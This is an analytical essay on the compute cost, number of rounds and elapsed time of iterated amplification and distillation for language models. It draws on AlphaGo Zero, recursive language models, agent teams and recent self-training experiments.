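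The book-summarisation project reported in detail how much human time it used, but gave no total for compute. People needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time the project spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. That implies an upper limit of roughly 26,000 hours, far more human work than the 2018 experiments simulated.

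The size of a tree gives an estimate of the compute needed to run it. An average book took about 200 calls to summarize its passages, 20 to summarize groups of those summaries, and a few more at higher levels. Each call could handle up to 2,048 tokens, so one book took up to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the largest model, about as much as training X on one of the 2018 puzzles.

Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into a model that could summarise a book in one call. That would have required a much longer context window, and they expected it to save little compute because the bottom-level tasks used most of it. Distillation doesn't remove the need to read a long text when a question depends on it, so a one-call model would still have had to read all the passages, about 120,000 tokens in total. Ignoring the compute used for attention, the amplification factor was therefore less than four.

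The results were also weaker than on the puzzles. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Errors built up as the model combined summaries, and whole-book summaries scored well below the individual steps. Training on tasks from the whole tree worked no better than training on one group of 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them. The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on the whole tree was worse than its predecessor, and the researchers could not establish why. They had not tuned the largest models much because of the compute required.

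Later experiments give some idea of how much training many rounds take, although they don't involve splitting questions. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter model to add numbers written in reverse. They started with 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits and 10,000 training steps. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers for 1,500 steps. Reaching 100 digits takes 84 rounds and 126,000 steps, more than 12 times the initial training.

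Each target took only one call, so almost all of the added compute went to training. The method worked on reversed addition without filtering, but on multiplication and mazes, errors accumulated until it failed. Lee and colleagues fixed this by discarding suspiciously short answers or by taking majority votes, though voting adds to the compute needed for generation. Starting from a pretrained model made progress much faster on several tasks.

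The largest models whose developers say they used iterated distillation and amplification come from the company Deep Cogito. According to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company trained eight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters for less than $3.5 million in total, including data generation and more than a thousand training experiments. That total excludes the pretraining of the Llama and DeepSeek models it started from. Deep Cogito amplified a single model by giving it more time to reason before it answered, then trained it to reach similar answers with less reasoning. No person split questions among copies of the model, so the $3.5 million can't be used to estimate the cost of amplification that works that way.

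## The cost of generating training targets with language models

In the 2018 experiments, generating targets roughly doubled the compute per question, but those questions and answers were only a few symbols long. With language models, the size of this increase depends on four quantities: the number of model calls used to produce each target (k), the average number of tokens each call processes (t), the length of the target in tokens (s), and the number of times training uses the target (e).

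### The ratio of generation to training

For a model with P active parameters, the calls take 2Pkt FLOP and training takes 6Pse. P cancels out:

generation / training = 2Pkt / 6Pse = kt / (3se)

Here t includes both the tokens a call reads and those it writes. In the cost ledger's invented example, where 11,000 tokens are read or written to produce a 1,000-token target, the ratio is 3.7 with one training pass and 0.37 with ten.

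If producing a target takes five model calls, each as long as the target, and training uses the target ten times, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is 5/30, or one sixth. If it takes twenty calls, each four times as long as the target, and training uses the target once, the ratio is 80/3, or about 27, and generation takes 96% of the total compute.

The second case is closer to how language models work today, because they often write pages of reasoning before a short answer. Distillation is meant to teach X to answer directly, so the reasoning adds to t but not to s. Systems that split up long documents can make hundreds of calls for one answer. Developers also tend to generate fresh text as the model improves, which keeps e low. They could lower the ratio by including the reasoning in the target, but X would then have to write it out every time someone used the model.

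The formula also assumes that training uses every target. If developers throw half of them away, the ratio doubles.

### Why generation takes more chip time than the FLOP count suggests

During training the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. During generation a model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the chip must load the model's weights from memory again, along with a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slowness of generation mainly to this memory traffic. Handling many requests together spreads each load of the weights over more tokens, but each request needs its own cache, so memory limits how many can run at once. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 23 billion active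 parameters, generating text with a large model of this type leaves most of a GPU's compute idle.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, if one call writes each rollout and training uses it once, the formula predicts that generation takes a third as much compute as training. In practice, generation takes several times as much chip time as training. The Allen Institute for AI used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, puts generation at about 5 times the compute of training, although the machine counts and waiting time imply 10. It reports a ratio of 14 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These ratios are 15 to 42 times what the formula predicts. Some of the difference may come from rollouts that training never used.

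Most figures from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning a reasoning model takes much less compute than generating its training data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models. Generating rollouts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, took 87% of the energy for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's own post-training. For the version without long reasoning, generation took 4.7 times as much energy as training during reinforcement learning. Generating the project's synthetic training data on a supercomputer emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs, including pretraining.

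Other teams report that generation takes a similar share of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took about 70% to over 90% of each training step. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), generation took 81.8% of the running time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

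Fine-tuning can take longer than generation when outputs are short. In measurements from *Libra* (2026), generating 1,000-token outputs took 30 seconds and training on them took 135 seconds. At 32,000 tokens, generation took 2,850 seconds and training took 527 seconds.

This could help iterated amplification, which replaces one long piece of reasoning with many shorter ones. Twenty calls of 1,000 tokens should take much less chip time than one call of 20,000 tokens if the calls don't depend on one another. The penalty of 15 or more comes from long rollouts, so it probably overstates the penalty for such a system.

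### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a system that closely resembles a single amplification step. It lets a language model answer questions about a text too long to read in one go:

1. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model sees only the text's length and a short extract.
2. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on some of them.
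3. The code saves the results as variables, and the top-level model sees a shortened printout.
4. The model writes more code until it has stored a final answer.

Because code makes the sub-calls, a short loop can start thousands of them. With one level of recursion, the sub-calls go to ordinary language models, but with more levels, a sub-call can split up its own text in the same way.

The table compares the average price of one direct call with that of one level of recursion. The GPT-5 system used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, called copies of itself, as X would in iterated amplification.

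| Task | Model | Direct call: score, price | Recursive: score, price | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | GPT-5 | 24, $0.13 | 62, $0.11 | 0.8 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 20, $0.13 | 56, $0.92 | 7 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a long list | GPT-5 | 44, $0.14 | 56, $0.43 | 3 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36, $0.06 | 48, $0.61 | 10 |
| Finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition | GPT-5 | 0.1, $0.16 | 58, $0.33 | 2 |
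| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1, $0.05 | 23, $1.02 | 20 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the multiples of 7 to 20 roughly measure the amplification factor in money. They measure compute imprecisely, because providers set different prices for reading and writing. Some repositories were also too long for a direct call, so the two prices in those rows don't always cover the same amount of text.

Splitting can save money when most of the text is irrelevant. One task supplied 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could take in. The recursive system searched them with code and scored 91 at an average cost of $0.99. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost $1.50 to $2.75.

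Allowing more levels of recursion did not make the price grow exponentially, because the model did not have to split every question. On the task about pairs, allowing GPT-5 three levels instead of one raised its score from 58 to 76 and the price from $0.33 to $0.39. For Qwen3-Coder, a second level doubled the price of the repository questions and slightly lowered the score. Qwen3-Coder often made mistakes in its code, and further recursion carried them into the sub-calls.

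The price also varied widely from run to run. With two levels, GPT-5 averaged $1.10 on the classification task, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few long runs pushed the average above it. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. In one run it worked out the answer, repeated the work five times with new sub-calls, then returned a wrong answer.

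Zhang and colleagues also did a small distillation run. They had a large Qwen model make 2,250 attempts at long-document tasks, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of those attempts. The smaller model's scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. Training took 48 H100 GPU-hours.

That figure doesn't include generating the 2,250 attempts. At $3 per GPU-hour, training would have cost $144. If each attempt cost between $0.61 and $1.02, as the same large model's runs did on the two list tasks, generating all of them would have cost between $1,400 and $2,300. Generation probably cost less than that, because a small model handled the sub-calls. The 8-billion-parameter model learned only to run the recursion, which is the job of H′ in iterated amplification. It did not learn to give the final answer in one call, so this run doesn't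 show what it would take to distill X.

### Teams of agents

Systems of several AI agents working on one task use far more tokens. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared teams of agents with pairs of agents working separately on a physics problem. The pairs used 70 to 143 million tokens in total. Teams of 5 used 173 to 271 million, and teams of 48 used 936 to 979 million, about 7 to 14 times as many as the pairs.

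For the same number of tokens, the teams of 5 did at least as well as the separate agents. The teams of 48 did worse than the separate agents at that token count and overtook them only after using several times as many tokens. Larger teams finished sooner and reached better final results, but they did not get more out of each token. The better results may still be worth the extra tokens in iterated amplification, because X must be trained on targets it could not have produced alone.

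*SwarmBench* (2026) tested whether teams of agents do better simply because they spend more, by giving a single agent the same budget as a team and letting it keep revising its work. The team still did better on three of the four tasks, so splitting up the work was a better use of the money there than more revision.

In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026), agents optimised hardware designs using a median of 5.8 million tokens per run, with a range from 1.1 to 45 million. Processing the median number of tokens with the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, the 10% allowance, which is 10²⁵ FLOP, would be enough to generate about 8.6 million targets, not counting the compute to train on them. If each target took as many tokens as a team of 48 agents used on the physics problem, the allowance would be enough for only about 50,000.

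### Sharing context and reusing targets

When several calls read the same text, a system can process it once and cache the result. If five copies of X each read a 10,000-token document and write 1,000 tokens, caching reduces the total from 55,000 tokens to 15,000. During reinforcement learning at Reflection, more than 94% of the agents' input came from the cache. For much of the run, the agents still processed more uncached input than they wrote, because each step of a long task resubmits the whole history. If 6% of a 90,000-token history is uncached, the system has to process 5,400 tokens at that step.

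A cached result also works only with the version of the model that produced it. Reflection updated its model after every training step, so the system had to reprocess a task's history at the next turn. Developers using iterated amplification could avoid this reprocessing by keeping the model X fixed while it generates a round of targets.

Caching doesn't let copies share what each one works out for itself. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes parallel workers that each had to rediscover conventions and assumptions that a single worker would have learned once. Fixing conflicts between their outputs added more time, and the total time could exceed that of one agent working alone.

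A model can also do some of its reasoning about a shared text before any questions arrive. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) found that this reduced the total cost when each text had many questions, but was less worthwhile when it had few. It helped most when the questions were easy to predict from the text. This approach would suit the 2018 experiments, which had up to 128 questions per context, but it might not suit a realistic set of training questions.

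Using each target four times would reduce the ratio in the second case above from 27 to about 7. Total compute falls only if the extra passes replace new targets and teach X nearly as much. Christiano and colleagues used each target about ten times. Reflection made six passes over one set of its model's outputs, but only to train a small helper model. Neither result shows how many times a frontier-scale X could usefully train on the same amplified answer.

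### Spending less on each question

Some questions need fewer calls than others. Snell compared making a fixed number of attempts per question with adjusting the amount and type of work to the question's difficulty. Adjusting the work reached about the same accuracy with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 16 attempts instead of 64. A scoring model's estimate of difficulty worked nearly as well as knowing the true difficulty.

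Iterated amplification would probably save less. X learns little from questions it already answers well, so most useful training questions are hard. On the hardest questions, Snell found that a model about 14 times larger generally did better than a small model given extra attempts, when both used the same total compute.

Time limits on long runs would also save tokens. Runs in the hardware-design experiments used a mean of 7.7 million tokens and a median of 5.8 million. Bringing the mean down to the median would save about 24% of the tokens. However, time limits could also remove the hardest questions from the training data, since those are likely to take longest.

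A smaller model could answer the subquestions, as GPT-5-mini did for GPT-5. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, the directed agents processed most of the tokens, so the potential saving is large. In the invented example, though, the five subanswers account for only 5,000 of the 11,000 tokens. Using a model a tenth the size for them would reduce the compute by only 41%, because the full-sized model would still have to read and combine the subanswers. The smaller model would also have to be reliable enough, since one wrong subanswer can spoil the target.

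### Faster generation

Storing a model's weights with fewer bits reduces memory traffic. In a simulation of agents' coding sessions, Reflection's 4-bit version produced at least 3.7 times as much text per GPU as the 16-bit version at the same speed per user. Its average score on 22 benchmarks was 0.45 percentage points lower. That loss is small for a single answer but could grow when each target depends on many subanswers. The gain in text per GPU might also differ when generating targets, because no user is waiting and developers can process larger batches.

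In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This leaves the probabilities of the main model's outputs unchanged, so it shouldn't lower the quality of the targets. Reflection's version reduces chip time by making generation 1.9 to 3.0 times faster, but it increases the FLOP count because the main model checks eight positions at a time and gains an average of about 4.4 tokens.

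Faster generation shortens only part of the training step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation became 1.77 times faster but the whole step only 1.41 times. Training Reflection's drafting model also took about 3,400 GPU-hours. If X changed a lot between rounds, developers might have to update the drafting model.

### Training on the model's own outputs

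Distillation usually trains the student on text generated by the teacher. Alternatively, the student can generate an answer, and the teacher can compute the probability of each possible next token at every point in it. The teacher then only has to process existing text, which chips do more efficiently than generating it. Reflection used this method to merge two specialist models into one. Training the merged model on text from the specialists was not enough to match them, but training it on its own answers with the specialists' probabilities closed most of the remaining gap. The length of its answers and the probabilities it gave them had levelled off after about 50 steps, or 200,000 rollouts, compared with the more than 80 million rollouts used in Reflection's reinforcement learning.

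In iterated amplification, the final call could act as the teacher by reading X's answer with the subanswers in its context. It would not need to write an answer, but other copies of X would still have to produce the subanswers. With twenty equal calls, removing the last one entirely would save only 5% of the compute, and X would also have to write its own answer. The method might help X copy the amplified system more accurately, which would slow the growth of errors from round to round, but it would do little to reduce the compute for each target.

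## How many rounds of distillation are needed

The more rounds training takes, the less compute each round can use. In the earlier example, a 10% overhead leaves 10²⁵ FLOP for amplification. If training makes ten passes over each target, four rounds could each use about 300 million targets from the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, but a thousand rounds could use only about 1.2 million each. In practice, most language-model experiments stop after two to six rounds, while DeepMind's best-known Go program ran for hundreds.

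### What counts as a round

Rounds are easy to count if developers freeze X, generate a set of targets, train on them and repeat, but harder to count in the 2018 design, where generation and training overlap.

One way to count rounds is by how often a new model replaces the one that generates targets. In the 2018 experiments, targets came from a running average over about 1,000 batches, and training lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, so the generating model was in effect replaced roughly 100 to 200 times. Rounds can also be counted by the number of levels that X has to learn in order, which gives the minimum needed. Permutation powering has five levels, so five long rounds could in principle have been enough, but the count based on replacements during training is higher by a factor of 20 or more.

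### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Suppose each round multiplies X's capability by 1 + g. After R rounds it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^R, so a hundredfold gain takes

R = ln 100 / ln(1 + g)

| Gain per round | Rounds for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 463 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 7 |

The 10% row matches the lenient condition from 2018, under which ten copies of X need only do 10% better than one. If X learned only half of that improvement in each round, the number of rounds would nearly double, to 94. "Capability" here has to mean something that can grow a hundredfold, such as the size of the problems X can solve, rather than a test score that starts at 50%.

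Gains may also shrink. If the first round adds g and each later gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total is

g + gq + gq² + … = g / (1 − q)

however long training continues. With a first gain of 10 points and q = 0.5, the total never exceeds 20 points, and three rounds already give 17.5.

Applying the same idea to percentage gains shows how strongly total growth depends on q. If the first round gives a 10% gain and each later gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is q times the one before, capability never grows by more than a factor of 1.1^(1/(1 − q)). That limit is 2.6 for q = 0.9 and 117 for q = 0.98. At q = 0.98, a hundredfold gain takes 168 rounds, compared with 48 if every round gives 10%. If q is much below 0.98, capability never reaches a hundredfold gain. An experiment with two or three rounds can't distinguish q = 0.98 from steady gains, because the third gain would still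 be 96% of the first.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-documented success with many rounds is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that played at random and gave it no human games. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

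1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, which the network then evaluates.
2. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each option.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner.

In AlphaGo Zero, the search is the amplification step, and training the network to predict the search's choices is distillation. The search runs 1,600 simulations per move, and each makes about one call to the network, so the amplification factor is about 1,600. Christiano wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that the network chases a moving target, because every improvement in the network also improves the search.

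DeepMind ran this process twice, with 25,000 games per iteration. The first run took about 3 days and produced 4.9 million games, or 196 iterations. The second used a network with twice as many layer blocks, took about 40 days and produced 29 million games, or 1,160 iterations.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives 1,960 iterations, calculated from 4.9 million games at 25,000 games per iteration. That division gives 196, so the published number is ten times too high. The paper also mixes two runs, pairing the 4.9 million games of the short run with the 40 days of the long one.

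Even the corrected figures may overstate the number of distinct models that generated games. The training process saved a new version of the network every 1,000 steps, about 700 times in the short run and 3,100 times in the long one. A new version took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. That threshold is two standard errors above an even score, so it screened out most lucky results. If no version passed, the current best kept generating games, so one network could produce several batches of 25,000. The tests took little compute. The 700 tests in the short run add up to 280,000 games, about 6% of its self-play total.

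The iterations also overlapped. Self-play, testing and training ran in parallel, and each training batch drew positions from the most recent 500,000 games, or 20 iterations' worth.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. If AlphaGo Zero generated games at a steady rate, it had completed about 100 iterations by then. At the end of the long training run, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

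After more than a thousand iterations, the final network's rating without search was only 3,055, which was 2,130 points below the amplified version that uses search. It was slightly weaker than the earliest AlphaGo, which also used search. Ord places the network alone at roughly the level of a human professional, which is impressive for a player that never looks ahead. But a developer who wanted the system's full strength would have to keep running search after training.

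AlphaGo Zero is also a poor precedent for a 10% overhead. If a game averages 200 moves, the short run made about 1.6 trillion network calls to generate its games. Training processed 1.4 billion positions, each requiring about as much arithmetic as three calls. Generating the games therefore took more than 300 times as much arithmetic as training.

### Why Go may mislead

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that this keeps the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. The person who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. A simulated game has a winner even if both players move at random, so the network gets accurate information about winning from the start of training. In iterated amplification, only the simplest questions offer similar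 grounding, because a person can answer them without help.

In Go, the program can also simulate the consequences of any move exactly, because the rules determine the next position. More search reliably produces better moves, whereas nobody has shown that splitting a question into more pieces keeps improving the answer. AlphaGo Zero shows that hundreds of rounds can work when each round's targets are reliably better than the model and an outside result, such as who won the game, corrects its mistakes. We can't estimate from this how many rounds would work without those advantages.

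### How many rounds language models have sustained

Repeated self-training of language models goes back at least to STaR (2022), in which a model attempts a set of problems, trains on the attempts that reach a correct answer, and repeats the process. Later methods such as ReST are variations on this process. These methods amplify the model by selecting from its attempts, without splitting questions into subquestions.

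*Better, Faster* (2026) compared several self-training methods over five rounds, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and medical exam questions. With STaR and a version of ReST, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the models overfitted to easy examples. With a new method that collected more of the hard examples, accuracy rose in all five rounds, but by less each time.

Other recent papers report the gain from each round. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a model to write small text-editing programs, with an exact checker to confirm the results. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained models to turn plain-English requests into spreadsheet formulas. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) repeated a distillation procedure on mathematics problems.

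| Experiment | Starting score | Gain in each round, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 46.0% | +7.2, +1.9 |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 38.0% | +5.1, +2.8 |
| *FormulaSPIN* | 70.1% | +2.4, +1.6, +0.8, then about 0 |
| *Progress-Aware Distillation* | 55.5% | +3.1, +2.6, +0.9, −1.1 |

If Strozzi's gains continued to shrink at the same rate, the totals would never exceed 9.8 points on the easier tasks and 11.3 on the harder ones. Two rounds had already produced 9.1 and 7.9 of those points, respectively. Even the shrinking-gain model overestimated progress on the spreadsheet formulas, where the first two gains give q = 0.67 and a limit of 7.2 points, but progress stopped at 4.8.

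Larger models may stop improving after fewer rounds. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had coding models of three sizes invent problems, write tests for them and solve them. The models then trained on solutions that behaved like many of the others. Over six rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was best after round six, the 14-billion model after round five and the 32-billion model after round four. On one set of basic Python problems, the smallest model rose from 72.0% to 85.2%, while the largest started at 86.2% and peaked at 89.9% after one round. The smallest model's published scores for rounds two and four are identical on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error, so the path between rounds is less certain.

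Iterated amplification may not plateau as these experiments did. A test score has a ceiling, so gains near the top must shrink even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Most of these experiments also used questions of roughly constant difficulty, whereas iterated amplification is supposed to move on to harder questions as X improves. The small addition model described earlier could go through 84 rounds because each round added a digit to the problems.

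### Whether the rounds reach anything new

Strozzi also tested whether training gave the model new abilities or only made existing ones more dependable. With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks and the original model 46.0%. With 64 attempts, the original model solved more, 68.0% to 61.5%. The same reversal occurred on the harder tasks and in all four independent training runs. Training had made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve, but left it unable to solve some others that the original model could.

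A checker can only confirm solutions that the model has already produced, so Strozzi allows that the result may be specific to this kind of training. He cites ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning in which models solved problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. ProRL trained for thousands of steps instead of a few rounds. Splitting questions might also get past this limit, since several correct subanswers can combine into an answer that no single attempt would produce.

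Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, worked out where one such limit lies. Their model solves a mathematics problem, reads its own solution and then solves the problem again. Suppose each new attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a correct one with probability b. If accuracy is currently a, the next attempt's accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Accuracy stops changing when a = f / (f + b). Each attempt multiplies the remaining gap to that limit by q = 1 − f − b. For a 4-billion-parameter model on two competitions, f was 3.84% and b was 1.96%, so q = 0.94 and the limit is about 66%, compared with 54% on the first attempt. At constant rates, ten refinements should bring accuracy to about 59%. It reached 63.6%, so the early refinements probably closed more of the gap than the average rates would produce.

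The team then distilled these refinements into the model over 100 small updates. They proved that, in an idealised version, n updates make the model's first attempt as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1. Training therefore lets the model produce on its first attempt what it could already reach by refining its answers, but no number of updates takes it beyond the limit of that refinement. The limit is fixed because the original model remains the teacher throughout. In iterated amplification, the improved model X answers the next round's subquestions, so the limit could rise.

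The number of updates can greatly overstate the number of effective rounds of distillation. Across five competitions, 100 updates raised the 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 55.8% to 61.9%. The original model reached 64.3% with ten refinements, so the 100 updates achieved less than ten would have if each had fully distilled one refinement. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model also fell short of what its original version reached with ten refinements, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly better.

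### What repetition adds

Several rounds also produce more training data than one, so a gain over several rounds doesn't prove that repetition was necessary. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs and predicted what they would print, while an interpreter supplied the correct output. Each round added programs that the latest model had got wrong at least once in four tries, bringing the total to 300, then 900, then 2,100. Over the three rounds, accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7%.

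Schröder then had the original model propose all 2,100 programs and trained on them once, which reached 14.6%. Three rounds still did 2.1 points better, but that difference was too small to be conclusive. If most of the benefit comes from the amount of data, developers could use fewer, larger rounds to reduce elapsed time. They couldn't eliminate the rounds needed to reach a new level, though, because the original model can't generate useful targets for questions far beyond its ability.

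On an earlier exam, the third-round models also failed 14% to 30% of the items that their predecessors had answered correctly, even though they had trained on all of the earlier data and more. Some of these failures came from random variation between training runs. In iterated amplification, such failures could spread to every higher level.

In the mathematics experiments, Wu and colleagues found clearer evidence that repetition helps. Compared with training guided by the original model's solutions, training guided by the improving model's solutions led to final first-attempt accuracy that was 1.7 points higher on one competition and 3.8 points higher on another. With ten refinements, the differences were 8.9 and 3.8 points.

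Repeated distillation achieves little without amplification. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. With enough data, a trait could persist for 20 cycles without getting stronger, but it usually faded when there was less data. A trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. The study measured behaviour, not capability, but it supports the idea that each round's improvement has to come from the amplified system.

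Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights and trained the model to prefer its own recent outputs. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this growth. Restarting could be safer, but it adds compute because each new model has to relearn the earlier material. Schröder's three rounds all restarted from the original model and took 825 training steps in total, 57% more than the last round alone.

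### Two rounds with a team of copies

The closest language-model counterpart to iterated amplification has run for only two rounds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) organised copies of a 27-billion-parameter model into teams for research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The tasks had no automatic check, and the same model designed each team's division of labour, did the work and judged the results.

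For each of eight training tasks, the model first searched for a good way to organise the team. The team then made 18 attempts, and the model ranked them by comparing the results in pairs. It trained on up to 15 of the best attempts per task, 119 in all. Stronger models judged the final performance but were not used in training.

On three new tasks, these judges preferred the model's work to the original model's 53.9% of the time after one round and 69.9% after two. The second-round model beat the first-round model 60.8% of the time, so the second gain was larger than the first. This is the pattern iterated amplification needs, in which a better model makes a better team, which produces better targets.

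Three test tasks and two rounds are little evidence for a trend. The model's judgments agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time before the first round, 91% after it and 93% after the second, which leaves little room for further improvement. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model's score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the margin of error. The model also learned to run a team and do its members' jobs, which is different from learning to give the team's answer in one call.

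### Ways the process could stall

Ord suggests applying AlphaGo Zero's recipe to language models. Developers would start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it with long reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 does. They would then train a new model to give the final answers without the reasoning, and repeat. He thinks this could carry a model a long way, possibly with much less time per round than between major pretraining runs, but he lists several ways it could fail:

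- It may plateau quickly.
- Each new model may need many more parameters.
- Each round may take too long.
- It may need too many rounds.
- The obstacles along the way may take years of engineering to overcome.

The experiments so far make it a serious possibility that gains will plateau early, at least when amplification consists of choosing among a model's own attempts. Even if the gains continued, compute would become a problem if the model had to keep growing. If X needed 10% more parameters in each round, with the same number of targets and tokens, it would be 97 times its original size by the end of 48 rounds. Together, the rounds would take 20 times as much compute as they would if X stayed the same size. The final model would also take 97 times as much compute per token to run as the original.

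Ord adds that the process might work in mathematics and coding but fail elsewhere. Most recent language-model experiments are in those two fields, where amplification is least needed because a program can often check the result.

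## How long the rounds take

Each round has to wait for the one before it, so even a developer with unlimited chips could not finish immediately. More chips shorten only the work that can run in parallel. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, sets the minimum time.

### The longest chain of calls

In the invented example used so far, five copies of X each write a 1,000-token subanswer, and a final call combines them. If X writes 50 tokens per second, each call takes 20 seconds, not counting the time needed to read text and write the subquestions. One target takes 120 seconds if the system asks the five subquestions in sequence. Asking them in parallel uses the same compute but takes 40 seconds, because the final call can't start until the subanswers are ready.

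| System | Calls per target | Time in sequence | Time in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, with a distilled X | 6 | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Full ten-level tree | 12.2 million | 7.7 years | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

Running the full tree in parallel would take enough chips for 9.8 million calls at once. With that many chips, distillation would produce each target only 5.5 times faster, even though it cuts the number of calls by a factor of two million. Distillation saves much more time when subquestions depend on one another. In permutation powering, for example, H′ couldn't write the second question until X had answered the first. By contrast, someone comparing transit designs could ask about cost and usefulness at the same time.

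According to *EffGen*, a 2026 paper on agents built from small models, a parallel group takes as long as its slowest member, plus the time to coordinate the members and combine their results. With n agents the speed-up is at most n, and agents that share one loaded model also compete for it, so the number of agents running at once is a poor guide to the time saved. *SwarmBench* instead divides the total duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time, which gives 3 for the five parallel subquestions.

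Developers can also train a model to shorten the critical path. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company Moonshot AI describes how it trained a lead agent to direct a team of subagents. The team works in stages, and its time is measured in

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Moonshot limited critical steps during training, not total steps, so extra subagents helped only if they shortened the longest branch. It also had to reward the lead agent for starting subagents, so that the agent wouldn't fall back on doing everything itself. It had to reward subtasks that subagents finished too, so that the lead agent wouldn't start subagents pointlessly. It phased out both rewards as training went on. On a test of broad web searches, the team of agents reached a given score in a quarter to a third of the time a single agent took. As the target score rose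 from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, from 1.8 to over 7 units, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. Web searches split easily into independent parts, so other tasks may gain less.

### The time for one round

A round consists of generating targets, training on them and testing the new model. An illustrative round might use a million targets, ten training passes and chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with generation reaching 5% of that peak and training 40%. Each stage also has an assumed minimum time. The slowest target takes 10 minutes to generate, training consists of 1,000 updates of at least one second each, and the longest test task takes 30 minutes.

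| Chips | Generation | Training | Testing | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.2 hours | 4.2 hours | 30 minutes | 16.9 hours |
| 10,000 | 73 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 minutes | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | 57 minutes |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the round about eight times as fast, but the second makes it only a little over twice as fast. Adding more chips after that would not shorten the round any further.

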